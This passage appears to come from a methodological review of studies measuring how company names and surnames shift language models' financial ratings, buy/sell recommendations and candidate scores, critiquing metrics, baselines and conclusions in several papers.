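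It isn't clear how much of this is bias about particular companies. Some ratings might change if the model received the same prompt twice, and only a repeat run would show how many. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratings go up about as often as they go down, as would happen with random variation.

Claude 3 Haiku's ratings mostly fall when the prompt contains a name, so randomness can't explain all the changes. But a slight drop for nearly every company would show a general effect of names rather than associations with particular companies. As with base rates in a cloze test, the tester should subtract the average change before looking at individual companies. The dataset covers five years, so the tester could also check whether the same company's rating moves in the same direction every year.

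The study concludes that GPT-3.5 rates smaller companies lower when given their names. The study's figures suggest the opposite, since the companies whose ratings rose were smaller on average than those whose ratings fell. In the other six models, the companies with higher ratings were larger, though often only slightly.

The study also checks whether the changes predict share prices. It compares later returns for companies whose ratings rose with those for companies whose ratings fell, using seven models and four time periods. Of these 28 comparisons, three reach the 10% significance level, about as many as we would expect by chance. A reliable link would have meant that the names gave the models useful information the text lacked.

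### Buying and selling with balanced evidence

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six generative models on 427 large American companies. Each prompt named a company and gave equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling its shares, and each argument promised a price change of 5%. They ran this ten times per company and calculated

preference = |number of "buy" answers − number of "sell" answers| / 10

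Average scores across sectors ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 for Llama 4 Scout and from 0.34 to 0.48 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3's average score fell from 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies to 0.67 for the smallest quarter. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models favor large companies.

This score can't support that conclusion because it doesn't measure whether a model favors buying or selling. A model that always recommends selling Apple gets a preference of 1 for Apple, the same as one that always recommends buying it. The results show only that answers about large companies were more one-sided. Zero is also the wrong baseline, because ten tosses of a fair coin would score about 0.25 on average. GPT-4.1 was therefore not very far from random choice.

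Another complication is that a separate model invented the arguments for each company, so the arguments on one side might have been more convincing for energy companies. A name-swap test, which uses the same arguments with different company names, would show whether the names matter.

In the second, more informative part of the experiment, models nearly always changed their answer when Lee and colleagues gave them only arguments against their earlier choice. They changed it much less often when the prompt included even a few arguments for that choice, although most of the arguments still opposed it. Models with more one-sided initial answers were generally the most resistant. This fits Prabhakaran and colleagues' finding that names mattered less when the rest of the text was clear.

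Removing a company's name from a prompt doesn't always make a generative model more balanced. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) tests removing the name and stock symbol from prompts for investment decisions. Of the methods it compares, this brought Llama 4 Scout closest to a balance between buying and selling. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B were already close to balanced, and removing the name gave them a positive bias. A prompt without a name is therefore not neutral, and neither is a cloze template that uses "the company" instead of a name.

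### Strong associations with little effect on decisions

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, measured associations and decisions in the same eight generative models, using Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. To measure associations, each model divided 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of school for people with a given surname. To measure decisions, the models scored fictional candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The candidates' qualifications stayed the same while the surname changed.

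| Model | Association: elite minus common surnames (points) | Decision: elite minus common surnames (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

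The three models with the strongest associations showed almost no effect on decisions. The largest effect was still small and came from a model with one of the weakest associations. For five of the eight models, the data were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction.

The correlation between association and decision was 0.201 (p = 0.633) using the raw decision scores and about −0.19 using the standardised figures in the table, so with eight models even its sign is uncertain. The small decision effects are stronger evidence than this correlation. Matching individual pairs of surnames within each model gave 80 data points and a correlation of only 0.065.

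Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores to candidates with any visible surname than to candidates without one, and the drop was largest for rare surnames. A tester who compared elite surnames only with no surname would have wrongly concluded that the model was biased against the elite. Someone testing company names could make the same mistake by comparing each rating only with the rating for a version without the name.

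The candidates came with four relevant pieces of evidence, and most prompts specified how to weigh them, which left little room for the surname to matter. Elite surnames also had no clear effect when prompts omitted the weights. This result may not carry over to financial news, which often provides less evidence, and where a company's name can be relevant in a way that a candidate's surname is not. Abdullah X's design would suit companies well, with reputation ratings replacing the status question and identical earnings reports replacing the candidates.
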